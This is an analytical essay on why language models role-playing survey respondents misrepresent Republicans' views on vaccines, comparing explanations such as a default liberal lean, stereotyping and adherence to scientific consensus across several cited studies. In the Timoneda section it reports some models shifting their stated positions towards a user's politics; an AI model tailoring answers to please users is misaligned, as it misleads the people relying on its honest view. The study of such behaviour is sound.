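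Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean is an attempt to please an imagined liberal researcher. That may be true, but their own follow-up suggests this doesn't explain most of the lean. When they told the models that an ordinary American or a retiree was answering a survey, the answers moved right less than a tenth as far as they did for a conservative Republican. So most people who don't mention their politics would probably still get answers with the lean.

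The lean is much weaker in ordinary conversation, at least for older GPT models. Aldahoul and colleagues had three other language models judge the replies in 883 real political conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The judges classed 80.8% of GPT's replies as neutral, 12.8% as liberal and 6.5% as conservative, a net liberal lean of 6.3 points. On the same questions, five newer models from other companies had net leans from 7.1 points (Grok 4.1 Fast) to 23.5 points (Mistral Large 3), though most of their replies were also neutral.

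The judges agreed with one another only moderately, and one of them was GPT-4o, among the most liberal models in the survey tests. If the judges shared the lean, they may have classed some mildly liberal replies as neutral. Human readers seem to notice the lean. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), the average approval score for GPT's default replies was 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side, although the difference varied a lot by issue.

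### Whether the lean carries over into role-played answers

Models with a liberal lean also tend to simulate Republicans less accurately than Democrats, as *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) found across most of the models and settings it tested. But one needn't cause the other. The simplest way it could do so is if a role-played answer is a blend of what the group thinks and what the model says by default:

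$$\text{predicted}_G = (1-w)\,\text{real}_G + w\,\text{own}$$

If some of a model's default remains when it predicts a group's views, its prediction can be written as $(1-w)\,\text{real}_G + w\,\text{own}$, where $\text{real}_G$ is the share of group $G$ who agree with a statement, $\text{own}$ is the model's own-voice figure, and $w$ is how much of the default remains. Suppose the own-voice figure is 95% for confidence that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children, and $w$ is 0.2. KFF's real figures are 79% for Democrats and 28% for Republicans, so the model would predict about 82% and 41%, which are about 3 and 13 points too high. On the MMR question, where the real figures are 92% and 78%, the same own-voice figure and $w$ would give errors of under 1 point and about 3 points.

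As long as the model's default is at least as favourable as the Democrats' real answer, the accuracy gap in this formula is $w$ times the partisan gap. A general lean would therefore produce a wider accuracy gap on polarised topics, as stereotyping would, so the wider gap can't show which is responsible. The direction of the errors is more informative, because a lean moves simulated Republicans' answers towards those of Democrats, while stereotyping moves them further away.

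*I Am Not Them* (2024) provides the clearest sign of such blending. By default, ChatGPT gave liberal values an average rating of 2.36 and conservative values −2.17. When told to be a Republican, it still rated liberal values higher, at 0.81 against 0 for conservative values. These ratings varied widely, though, and the comparison is with ChatGPT's default ratings, not real Republicans' ratings.

Post-training might also widen the gap by improving how models represent one side more than the other. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* found that models trained on human feedback were generally easier to steer, especially towards views associated with liberals. A model could then represent conservatives less accurately than liberals even if post-training had not made it worse at representing conservatives.

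In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four language models vote on 47 proposals, first with no role and then as each of 710 members. With no role, the larger models voted most like the centre-left and liberal groups. When role-playing, all four models predicted members' votes most accurately for the centre-left, the liberals and the Greens, and least accurately for the far right, the national conservatives and the far left.

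A tendency to vote yes too often would explain this pattern more simply than a political lean carrying over. Around 77% of the real votes were in favour, and the two largest models supported all but four proposals when given no role. A model that votes yes too often will do well for mainstream groups, which usually vote yes, and badly for groups on either edge, which oppose more. This would also explain the poor results for the far left, which a left-wing lean would not. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the debate speeches in the prompt with versions arguing the opposite, their best model stopped voting yes too often, so at least part of the problem came from the prompt.

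Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that models can drop the lean quite easily. When the person asking was introduced as a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved closer to real Republicans' answers, by an average of 0.081 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80, though across only six models). Some models may have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer as a conservative, which would make this effectively a test of role-play. The shift also doesn't show how accurate the answers were, because a model's answers can be closer to Republicans' than to Democrats' and still exaggerate what Republicans think.

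Errors in other studies run in different directions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, simulated voters moved left as models wrote more of their profiles, as expected if a model fills gaps with its own defaults. But in Shor and colleagues' tests, about half of GPT-3.5's error cancelled out when they combined the parties. A liberal lean would have shifted both parties the same way, leaving little to cancel. A liberal lean should also make simulated Republicans too trusting of vaccines, yet in Huang and Lee's tests the model with the widest accuracy gap erred furthest towards scepticism.

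## The view that scientific consensus, not polarisation, is the cause

When a model isn't playing a role, its answers tend to lean liberal and to agree with scientists, and either tendency could affect the answers it gives in a role. On vaccines, the scientific consensus is closer to what most Democrats tell pollsters.

Some reasons for distrusting vaccines are false. The best known is the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Developers train models to give accurate answers, so a model will normally deny the link when asked about it. If that training also affects role-play, the model will resist making the claim even when playing a character who believes it. More Republicans than Democrats believe such claims, so on this view the model will misrepresent more Republicans.

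On this view, polarisation only determines which party the misrepresented people belong to. Suppose 30% of each party believed a false claim, and a model portrayed only half of those people as believing it. The model would underestimate belief by 15 percentage points in both parties, so it would be equally accurate for each. If 30% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats believed the claim, the same model would be 15 points too low for Republicans and 5 for Democrats. It would still misrepresent believers in both parties equally often, and it would be less accurate for Democrats on any false claim that more Democrats believe.

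Most of this is easy to accept. The doubtful part is whether training for accuracy really carries over into role-play.

### Facts, values and trust

People sceptical of vaccines make at least three kinds of statement. "Vaccines cause autism" is a factual claim, and the evidence contradicts it. "Parents should decide whether to vaccinate their children" is a value judgement, which no study could refute. "Health agencies aren't candid about side effects" is partly a factual claim, since an agency either withheld something or didn't, but it mostly expresses how much someone trusts officials.

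Accuracy conflicts with faithful role-play only on the factual claim. A model can write an argument that parents should decide, or explain why someone distrusts an agency, without stating anything false.

For each kind of question, polls include an example with about the same gap between the parties. The table's figures for the factual claim come from Gallup's 2024 poll, and those for the other two come from Pew's 2025 poll.

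| Statement | Kind | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent | Factual claim | 31% | 5% | 26 |
| Parents should have a major role in childhood vaccine policy | Value judgement | 71% | 46% | 25 |
| Drug companies' interests influence vaccine researchers' findings most of the time | Judgement of trust | 45% | 22% | 23 |

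Testing this with these questions would take fairly little work. If the size of the partisan gap determined how badly a model does, its accuracy gap should be similar on all of them. If adherence to science were the cause, the accuracy gap should be much wider on the question of whether vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent.

Factual beliefs and value judgements overlap in practice. Some parents want to make the vaccination decision themselves because they believe measles is mild, and a model that leaves out this false belief may describe their value judgement poorly.

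### Timoneda's experiment

The best evidence that models treat settled and unsettled questions differently is an experiment on what they tell users with different politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 scripted conversations with six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4.

Most conversations opened with seven messages from an invented user, whose views Timoneda assigned at random. The abortion conversations, for instance, used five types of user, from one who wanted it "completely illegal, no exceptions" to one who wanted it legal without qualification. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Each model had 50 conversations with each type of user, and 50 more in which the user asked the question without revealing any views. The other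 topics were Catalan independence, climate change, whether Nazism was evil, and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda included the pizza question to show how models behave when nothing is at stake.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 first classified each answer by whether the model had taken a position, counting an overview of both sides that endorsed neither as a refusal. They then scored each position from 0 to 10. The two judges agreed on 94% of the classifications. Their scores had a correlation of 0.74 with a person's scores on 145 answers from a pilot study.

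After the main experiment, Timoneda repeated the procedure with the question "So are vaccines safe and effective?", which produced 5,400 answers. A score of 0 meant rejecting vaccines outright and 10 meant fully agreeing with the medical consensus. Mentioning rare side effects did not lower the score. GPT-5.5 was the only model that scored these answers, including its own.

The shift in the table is how far a model's answers moved towards the user's side for each step along the five types of user, counting only answers that took a position.

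| Model | Abortion: refused | Abortion: shift per step | Vaccines: refused | Vaccines: shift per step | Vaccines: first answer if the user revealed no views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0% | 0.06 | 9.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0% | 0.00 | 8.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0% | 0.05 | 9.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0% | 0.24 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | 9% | 0.61 | 10.00 |
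| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0% | 0.70 | 6.98 |

GPT's answers on abortion depended heavily on the user's politics. They averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users, close to "legal in nearly all cases", and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Timoneda describes this as mirroring every user, but the answers were much closer to liberals' views, while conservatives typically got a compromise. On vaccines, the answers shifted by 0.06 points per step, or only about a quarter of a point between the most sceptical and the most accepting users.

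The other models mostly refused to take a position on abortion. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and every other group 5% of the time or less. On vaccines, Claude answered everyone, and its average score was at least 9.87 for every type of user who had revealed a view.

Grok and Gemma were less consistent on vaccines. Grok's answers averaged 5.21 for strongly sceptical users and 3.71 for moderately sceptical ones, so they leaned somewhat towards the moderate sceptics' side. Gemma refused to take a position in 47% of its answers to strongly sceptical users, and the answers it did give to sceptics averaged about 8. Timoneda counts Gemma among five models that stay with the consensus. This seems generous, because Gemma's shift was nearly as large as Grok's.

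These results may not last. Timoneda also ran the abortion conversations with the older Grok 3, whose answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.24 when it took a position. The same judge gave Grok 4.3's answers to those users an average score of 4.41.

### Why the contrast separates polarisation from factual status

Whether a question has a settled answer explains GPT's behaviour much better than whether it is partisan. Abortion and vaccines both divide Americans by party, so if models adapted to the user whenever a topic was partisan, GPT should have done so on both. The comparison isn't perfect, because the parties agree about many vaccines, and GPT might adapt more on topics that divide them more. But climate change is also highly partisan, and GPT's answers on it moved by only 0.01 per step. Pizza toppings aren't partisan, yet all six models moved towards the user's preference.

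Moral consensus can also settle an answer. Almost every answer on Nazism received the top score, even when the user had expressed sympathy for the Nazis. Timoneda attributes this to developers weighing the consequences of different replies. Nearly any clear answer on abortion can look partisan, but a firm answer is easy to defend when evidence or a widely shared moral norm supports it. Weighing consequences isn't quite the same as training for accuracy, but it would lead to the same answers about vaccines.

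The experiment also changed both the topic and the kind of question. The abortion question was about what the law should be, while the vaccine question was about what is true. Timoneda didn't ask whether schools should require vaccination, which would have changed the kind of question but not the topic. The scoring also mixed the two kinds to some extent. An answer that the vaccine schedule is too aggressive would score only 3 or 4, though a person can think that without disputing that each vaccine is safe.

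More importantly, all of these answers give the model's own view. The sceptical user asked for its honest view and did not ask it to speak for sceptics. The experiment therefore supports the claim that most models stick to the medical consensus when asked for their own view, but it doesn't show that they misjudge people who reject that consensus.

### Models that play people who are wrong

Some evidence suggests that accuracy carries over into role-play. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had language models play groups of people exchanging opinions. The groups tended to converge on the scientifically accurate view. Chuang and colleagues concluded that this limits how useful such simulations are for studying why people resist the consensus on issues like climate change.

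Disagreement returned when new prompts gave the simulated people confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. So the language models could sustain a mistaken view, but didn't by default. This result was consistent with earlier, simpler computer models of how opinions spread. Agreement with those models is a weaker test than agreement with a survey of real sceptics, who might be more or less stubborn than the simulated ones.

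Later research suggests that a model's own tendencies affect simulated opinions more generally. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compares several mathematical accounts of how simulated people change their minds. The largest improvement in predictions came from adding a bias term, which represents a pull towards a position that depends on the model and the topic. Llama 3.1 followed this pull almost entirely, while Qwen3 paid the most attention to what the others said. In simplified form, such an account looks like this:

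$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\bar{x}_t + \lambda b$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is a simulated person's next opinion, $\bar{x}_t$ is the average opinion of the people they hear from, $b$ is the position the model drifts towards, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull.

Repeated conversation makes the effect look large, as an invented example shows. Suppose everyone in a group starts at 2 on a ten-point scale of trust in vaccines, the model drifts towards 9, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The group moves only to 2.7 after one round but reaches about 6.6 after ten. A simulated survey respondent usually answers once, so the drift that Chuang and colleagues found over many exchanges could be much smaller in a simulated sample, even if the cause is the same.

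Models can also tend towards consensus regardless of whether it is accurate. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated people agreed on the facts, probably because the models already knew them, and other work in which post-trained models tended towards consensus even when they weren't given a role. A group of simulated vaccine sceptics might then come to agree with everyone else because post-training has made the model agreeable. But Chuang and colleagues' groups converged on the accurate answer in particular, which suggests that knowledge was at least part of the reason.

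If this explanation is right, a model's knowledge of the science should affect its answers even when it is told to play someone who thinks vaccines cause autism. It might mention the studies that found no link, or take a milder position, such as wanting more research. Its errors should always make sceptics look more trusting of vaccines than they are, whereas stereotyping would usually make Republicans look more sceptical than they are.

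### Training for truthfulness and the liberal lean

Training for accuracy may also produce a political lean, which would make this explanation hard to separate from one based on a general political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score possible replies during post-training so that developers can adjust the assistant to give higher-scoring ones. They trained reward models on several popular datasets of true and false statements, then tested how the models scored political statements.

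The reward models tended to favour left-leaning statements. Reward models that other developers had trained on people's preferences showed a similar lean, which was stronger in larger models. An assistant trained to score well with such a reward model could become more liberal even if nobody intended it to.

This result may arise because the datasets contain more corrections of false claims popular on the right, or because the people who compiled them had political assumptions of their own. Accurate statements and left-leaning ones may also be worded similarly. Fulay and colleagues treat the result as a reason to question both the datasets and what models learn about truth and politics.

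A model's agreement with the medical consensus on vaccines could therefore have the same source as its liberal lean. Topics where scientific consensus and liberal opinion do not coincide would help to separate the two. If a model favours liberal answers on taxes, where the disagreement is largely about values, accuracy alone is a poor explanation. A liberal lean, in turn, would not explain well why a model rejects a false claim that is popular on the left.

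### What developers and the US government ask for

Developers' written rules may show whether they want models to avoid voicing false beliefs. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. An earlier version, whose headings Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, told models to "assume an objective point of view" but also to "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The December 2025 version, in force when Timoneda collected the data, covered political topics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits".

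OpenAI introduced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Of its five core values, honesty and transparency matters most for disputed facts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

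Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. It says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that these rules directly shape Claude's behaviour through training, but warns that Claude won't always live up to them. Anthropic also wants Claude to be politically even-handed, which it defines as being factually accurate, representing several perspectives where there is no consensus, and giving the strongest version of a view when someone asks for it.

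These aims are compatible on vaccines. Claude should tell a user that vaccines don't cause autism, and it should also be able to write a good case for letting parents decide. A model can be truthful about what it knows without making a simulated sceptic less sceptical. If models do make simulated sceptics less sceptical, it is more likely a side effect of training than something either company asked for.

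The companies' tests of political bias are less clear about disputed facts. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests for opposing political positions and compares the quality of the two replies. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that Claude, when grading, marked down pairs in which one side got deeper arguments or better evidence. This standard is sensible for tax policy, but honest replies about whether vaccines cause autism would have to give one side better evidence. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on the test and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%.

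OpenAI's test uses questions worded with different political slants. It penalises a model for covering contested topics one-sidedly, expressing political opinions as its own, or amplifying a user's emotional language. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The meaning of "contested" also matters, because vaccine safety is contested among American voters but mostly not among medical researchers.

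Neither test measures how accurately a model represents the beliefs of a party's supporters. A model could score very well on both and still produce a poor simulated sample of Republicans.

The American government has put pressure on developers too. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publicity for its test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and The Decoder also described a connection as likely. Trump's July 2025 executive order on the subject requires models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when asked for facts and to be ideologically neutral. Developers could find it hard to meet both requirements on vaccines, because a plain statement of the evidence may look partisan to people who reject it, including some officials now responsible for vaccine policy.

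### Describing a belief without asserting it

One objection to the whole argument is that it's possible to describe a belief accurately without sharing it. "This man thinks vaccines cause autism" can be a true sentence even though vaccines don't cause autism. Training a model to be accurate should, if anything, make it better at estimating how many Republicans hold a false belief.

Timoneda's experiment offers a little support for this. After the questions about climate change, the user asked the model to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). When Gemma gave a number, it placed strongly sceptical users at 0.58 on average and those who strongly accepted the evidence at 8.42. When it took a position of its own on climate change, that position averaged more than 9.4 for both groups. Gemma had inferred that the sceptics were conservative without adopting their views. However,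 this was an easy task because the users had just explained their views, and GPT gave a number in only 4 of 250 conversations.

The reply to the objection is that most simulated surveys require the model to answer as the person, not describe the person's views. Its whole output may be the word "disagree" after the statement "Vaccines are safe". A model giving false medical information in its own voice would write the same thing. Training that discourages false medical information could easily discourage the simulated answer too, unless the developer also used examples to train the model to tell them apart.

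Researchers could test this explanation by asking a model what percentage of Republicans think vaccines are unsafe, and separately having the same model answer as several hundred individual Republicans. If accuracy training is to blame, the percentage should be about right, but the role-played answers should show too much trust in vaccines. Gong and colleagues found that asking for percentages worked better, but this doesn't settle the cause, because most of their questions were about policy, where neither answer is factually false.

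The comparison would also have to include value judgements, such as whether parents should decide if their children are vaccinated. If a model's role-played Republicans differed from real ones as much on those questions as on safety, factual accuracy could not be the main cause. Some GPT predictions fit the consensus explanation because they show every respondent agreeing that vaccines are safe, but a model that gave everyone the most common answer would produce the same result.

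## What tests on vaccine questions show

The four explanations predict different errors in how models simulate views on vaccines. If models stereotype by party, simulated Republicans should be more sceptical than real ones. If models' adherence to scientific consensus affects their role-played answers, simulated Republicans should be less sceptical than real ones. A general liberal lean would have the same effect, but it should also produce similar accuracy gaps on topics unrelated to science. If polarisation makes party a good guide to opinion, errors should be small, especially on the most partisan questions.

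Most of the evidence comes from Huang and Lee, who compared three models' predictions with 340 Americans' answers to the 2022 General Social Survey. One question was whether respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, on a scale from "strongly agree" (1) to "strongly disagree" (5). The other was how much confidence they had in the federal government to ensure that COVID-19 vaccines are safe. The options were "a great deal" (1), "only some" (2) and "hardly any" (3).

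Huang and Lee tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the basic prompt, they told the model to assume it was a US resident giving an interview in 2022, described one respondent in a few sentences, and asked for a single number. They ran the prompt ten times for each respondent and question and kept the most common reply. Claude and Gemini gave almost the same reply every time, while GPT was less consistent, particularly on vaccine safety.

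### Errors by party on vaccine safety

All three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. The last column of the table shows how much the error grew with each step on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, with the respondent's age, sex, education, income and religion held constant.

| Model | Error for Democrats | Error for Republicans | Accuracy gap | Extra error per step |
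|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 1.02 | 0.19 |

The models were about equally accurate for Democrats and differed almost entirely in how large their errors were for Republicans. Party was the only one of the six facts associated with larger errors in every model. The result for GPT is the least certain, because its extra error per step has a margin of error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the estimate.

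These groups are small. Judging by Huang and Lee's percentages, the sample had roughly 70 Republicans, 130 Democrats and 140 Independents. Huang and Lee count people who only lean towards a party as Independents.

GPT's error was largest for Independents, at 0.99. It predicted that 68% of all respondents, or about 230 people, would strongly agree that vaccines are safe. Even if every Democrat were among them, about 100 would have to be Independents or Republicans, roughly twice as many as actually gave that answer in those two groups. GPT may have treated many Independents as Democrats.

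### Opposite mistakes

The models' overall predictions show that they didn't share one bias.

| Answer to "vaccines are safe" | Real | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 35.9% | 68.2% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Agree | 34.4% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 63.2% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 25.6% | 0% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Disagree | 3.2% | 0% | 32.1% | 12.6% |
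| Strongly disagree | 0.9% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |

All of GPT's simulated respondents agreed, while 34% of Claude's disagreed, about eight times the real share. Combining each model's average error with its average shift shows how much of the error was towards agreement and how much was towards disagreement. About 91% of GPT's error was towards agreement, and about 79% of Claude's was towards disagreement. Gemini's error was split almost evenly.

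GPT's mistakes are what one would expect if adherence to scientific consensus affected its role-play, but a liberal lean would produce much the same mistakes. Claude's mistakes look like stereotyping. It must have assigned most of the scepticism to Republicans and Independents, because its error for Democrats would have been much larger if many of the sceptics it simulated had been Democrats.

This makes it hard to find a single explanation for all models. Huang and Lee cite earlier research on global warming suggesting that models trained to be factually correct may struggle to simulate people who reject the science, but they point out that this can't explain errors in both directions. The explanation also fits Claude poorly. In Timoneda's conversations, another Claude model, Opus 4.8, stuck firmly to the medical consensus when answering as itself, so agreeing with scientists doesn't seem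 to stop a model from simulating plenty of sceptics.

Claude did have a fairly good idea of who was more sceptical than whom. Huang and Lee measure this partly with weighted kappa, which compares a model's squared errors with those it would make if its predictions had nothing to do with the real answers:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{mean squared error if unrelated}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the predictions are no better than unrelated ones. Claude scored 0.32, Gemini 0.24 and GPT 0.14. Claude had the highest kappa but also the largest mean absolute error. This is possible because kappa is higher when predictions are spread out in roughly the right order, and Claude's predictions had 1.64 times the variance of the real answers. Claude seems to have identified which kinds of people were likelier to doubt vaccines but greatly exaggerated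 how much they did.

An accurate average can hide large errors for one political group. Across the whole sample, Gemini's average prediction was only 0.05 categories from the real average, but it was off by 1.23 categories for the typical Republican.

All three models predicted few neutral answers, although a quarter of respondents gave one. On the other question, they chose the middle option, "only some" confidence, too often, so they don't avoid middle options in general. Huang and Lee suggest that people often choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they have no opinion, whereas a model given a profile tends to infer one. They also cite a Pew study in which real people chose "not sure" 16% of the time and simulated people 4%. If that is the reason, the models misjudge people who have made up their minds about vaccines and also leave out many who haven't.

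### Whether Republicans are simply harder to predict

Models might do worse for Republicans because Republicans' answers vary more, which would make them harder for any method to predict. On vaccine safety, Huang and Lee's regression, which used the same six facts, had an error of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for Gemini, 0.82 for GPT and 0.97 for Claude. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other respondents' real answers, which the models were not given.

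A much cruder method needs no such data. A program that answered "agree" for everybody would be one category out for the 35.9% who strongly agreed and the 25.6% who were neutral, two out for the 3.2% who disagreed, and three out for the 0.9% who strongly disagreed. Its average error would be

$$0.359 + 0.256 + 2(0.032) + 3(0.009) \approx 0.71$$

This does better than all three models under the basic prompt. Huang and Lee tried six prompts, and only one of the 18 combinations of model and prompt did better, with an error that was also about 0.70.

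The published figures also show whether this crude method would be less accurate for Republicans. If $m$ is a group's average answer and $p$ is the share of the group who strongly agreed, the error from guessing "agree" (2) for everyone in the group is

$$\text{error} = m - 2 + 2p$$

The last term is needed because people who answered 1 lower the average but still add to the error. In this sample, Republicans' average answer was 0.64 categories closer to disagreement than Democrats', and 22.5% of Republicans strongly agreed, compared with 53.1% of Democrats. The extra error for Republicans is therefore 0.64 + 2(0.225 − 0.531), or only about 0.03.

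A slightly more complex program would use each person's party, guessing "strongly agree" for Democrats, since more than half of them gave that answer, and "agree" for Republicans.

| Method | Extra error for Republicans |
|---|---|
| "Agree" for everyone | 0.03 |
| "Strongly agree" for Democrats, "agree" for Republicans | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02 |

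A method that used only party predicted Republicans' answers to this question almost as well as Democrats'. Greater disagreement among Republicans might account for about a third of GPT's accuracy gap, but for very little of Gemini's or Claude's. Most of the gap comes from what the models wrote when told to be a Republican.

### Confidence in federal oversight

The question about federal oversight divided the parties more. In this sample, 70% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence that the government would ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The parties' average answers differed by 43% of the scale's range, compared with 16% on vaccine safety. If a wider partisan gap made models less accurate about Republicans, their accuracy for the two parties should have differed more on this question.

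Huang and Lee found smaller differences between groups here. Only Gemini's error was clearly larger for more Republican respondents, rising by 0.06 categories per step. The increases for Claude (0.03) and GPT (0.01) were small enough to be due to chance. Age had a more consistent effect, with all three models making their largest errors for people aged 56 or over.

Part of this comes from the scale, because an answer can't be off by as many points on a three-point scale as on a five-point one. The next table adjusts for this by dividing the increase in error from strong Democrats to strong Republicans by the range of each scale.

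| Model | Vaccine safety | Federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 19% |

GPT and Claude still had a smaller accuracy gap on the more partisan question, while Gemini's gap was about the same on both. None of these results fits the idea that polarisation widens the gap. But this compares only two questions, and they also differ in subject, as one is about a medical fact and the other about trust in the government.

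A small accuracy gap also doesn't mean that the models represented Republicans well, because they could have done badly for both parties. Their overall predictions suggest that GPT did badly for both.

| Confidence in federal oversight | Real | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 42.6% | 5.0% | 13.8% | 27.6% |
| Only some | 37.6% | 85.9% | 58.2% | 55.6% |
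| Hardly any | 19.7% | 9.1% | 27.9% | 16.8% |

GPT put only 17 people in the most confident category, although about 90 Democrats had chosen it, so it must have been wrong about more than half of the Democrats in the sample. On this question, a program that answered "only some" for everybody would be 0.18 categories more accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, because so many Democrats chose the top answer. GPT gave that middle answer for 86% of respondents, so its errors seem even across the parties partly because the answer suited Democrats so poorly.

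These results are also evidence against a general liberal lean in the models. Joe Biden was president in 2022, and confidence in federal oversight was mostly a Democratic position. A model that leaned towards Democrats' views should therefore have overstated people's confidence, but all three models understated it. GPT's answers don't look like party stereotyping either, since a model that exaggerated the parties' positions would have put most Democrats in the top category and many more Republicans in the bottom one.

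The results fit better with the view that polarisation makes opinions easier to predict, but only for methods that make use of the six facts, which include party. On vaccine safety, the regression's error was about 1% lower than the error from guessing "agree" for everyone. On federal oversight, its error was 0.49, which was 22% lower than the 0.62 from guessing "only some" for everyone. The six facts were therefore much more useful on the question that divided the parties more. On that question, Gemini achieved most of the regression's improvement, with an error of 0.52, while GPT and Claude achieved none of it, with errors of 0.62 and 0.64.

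### What happened when party came first

Huang and Lee wrote six versions of the prompt. They put party first, in the middle or last in the profile, and wrote each of these both casually and in the style of a formal survey record. If models rely too much on party, making it more prominent might make their predictions worse.

The opposite happened on federal oversight. Listing party first instead of last in the casual prompt reduced the average error by 0.08 categories for GPT and 0.09 for Claude, but hardly changed it for Gemini. It also raised weighted kappa by 0.16 for GPT and 0.12 for Claude. On vaccine safety, the errors fell slightly in all three models, though this could be due to chance, and each model's overall distribution moved closer to the real one.

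This suggests that GPT and Claude had been giving too little weight to party on questions about federal oversight, where it was most informative. The evidence is weaker for questions about vaccine safety. Every version of the prompt mentioned party, so the experiment can't show what the models would have predicted without it. The results also cover the whole sample, so a lower average error could come from better predictions for either party.

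Combining a formal prompt with party in first place raised kappa on federal oversight by 0.18 for GPT, 0.13 for Claude and 0.07 for Gemini. The increases for GPT and Claude remained statistically significant after Huang and Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, but Gemini's did not. Gemini's average error stayed the same, and its kappa rose because its predictions were more spread out.

On federal oversight, the formal prompts raised Claude's kappa but moved its overall distribution further from the real one, by about 0.04 on the Wasserstein measure. The same change brought GPT's and Gemini's distributions closer. A researcher who chose the prompt by checking individual predictions could therefore end up with a worse simulated poll. Testing it only on GPT would not have revealed this problem with Claude.

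The formal tone seems to have done little for individual accuracy. In a follow-up, Huang and Lee tested wording and layout separately and found that most of the improvement came from listing the facts as labelled fields instead of writing them as sentences. Labelled fields also make party easier to pick out, which may be why the benefits of a list and of putting party first partly overlapped for Claude. Huang and Lee say they reached this interpretation after seeing the results.

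On vaccine safety, the formal prompt had its clearest effect on Claude, reducing its average error from 0.97 to 0.84 and bringing its distribution of answers considerably closer to the real one. But with every version of the prompt in the main experiment, Claude's error on this question was higher than that of a program that always answered "agree".

Trivial changes could affect the results about as much as deliberate ones. When Huang and Lee gave family income as a range instead of a single figure, GPT's distribution on vaccine safety moved 0.12 further from the real one and Claude's moved 0.13 closer. Repeating the basic prompt one to two months later also shifted both, again in opposite directions. They cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which changing the order of facts and the framing of the prompt altered predicted COVID-19 vaccination rates, with different effects in different models.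 The exact size of any of these errors therefore deserves little weight. The direction of each model's bias on vaccine safety was more stable and did not change when the prompts presented income differently.

### How far the results apply today

The 340 respondents weren't a representative sample of Americans. Both vaccine questions were in an optional online follow-up, which only 38% of eligible people completed. Huang and Lee kept only those who had answered five vaccine questions and given all six facts about themselves, and they didn't weight the sample to match the population. This matters less when comparing a model with the same 340 people than when estimating what Americans think. But the sample included only about 70 Republicans, so a few unusual respondents could noticeably change that party's results.

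The survey is also four years older than the models' predictions. The prompts said that the interview took place in 2022, but the models may have learned from text written later, after Republicans had become more doubtful about some vaccines. Claude might have made Republicans too sceptical partly because it was describing this later period. Huang and Lee's data can't show whether this happened. The time gap wouldn't explain why GPT predicted that everyone would agree, or why Claude put disagreement at 34% when even recent polls find that most Republicans think the established childhood vaccines are safe.

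The results on federal oversight have probably aged worse, because Democrats' trust in federal health agencies has dropped sharply since 2022.

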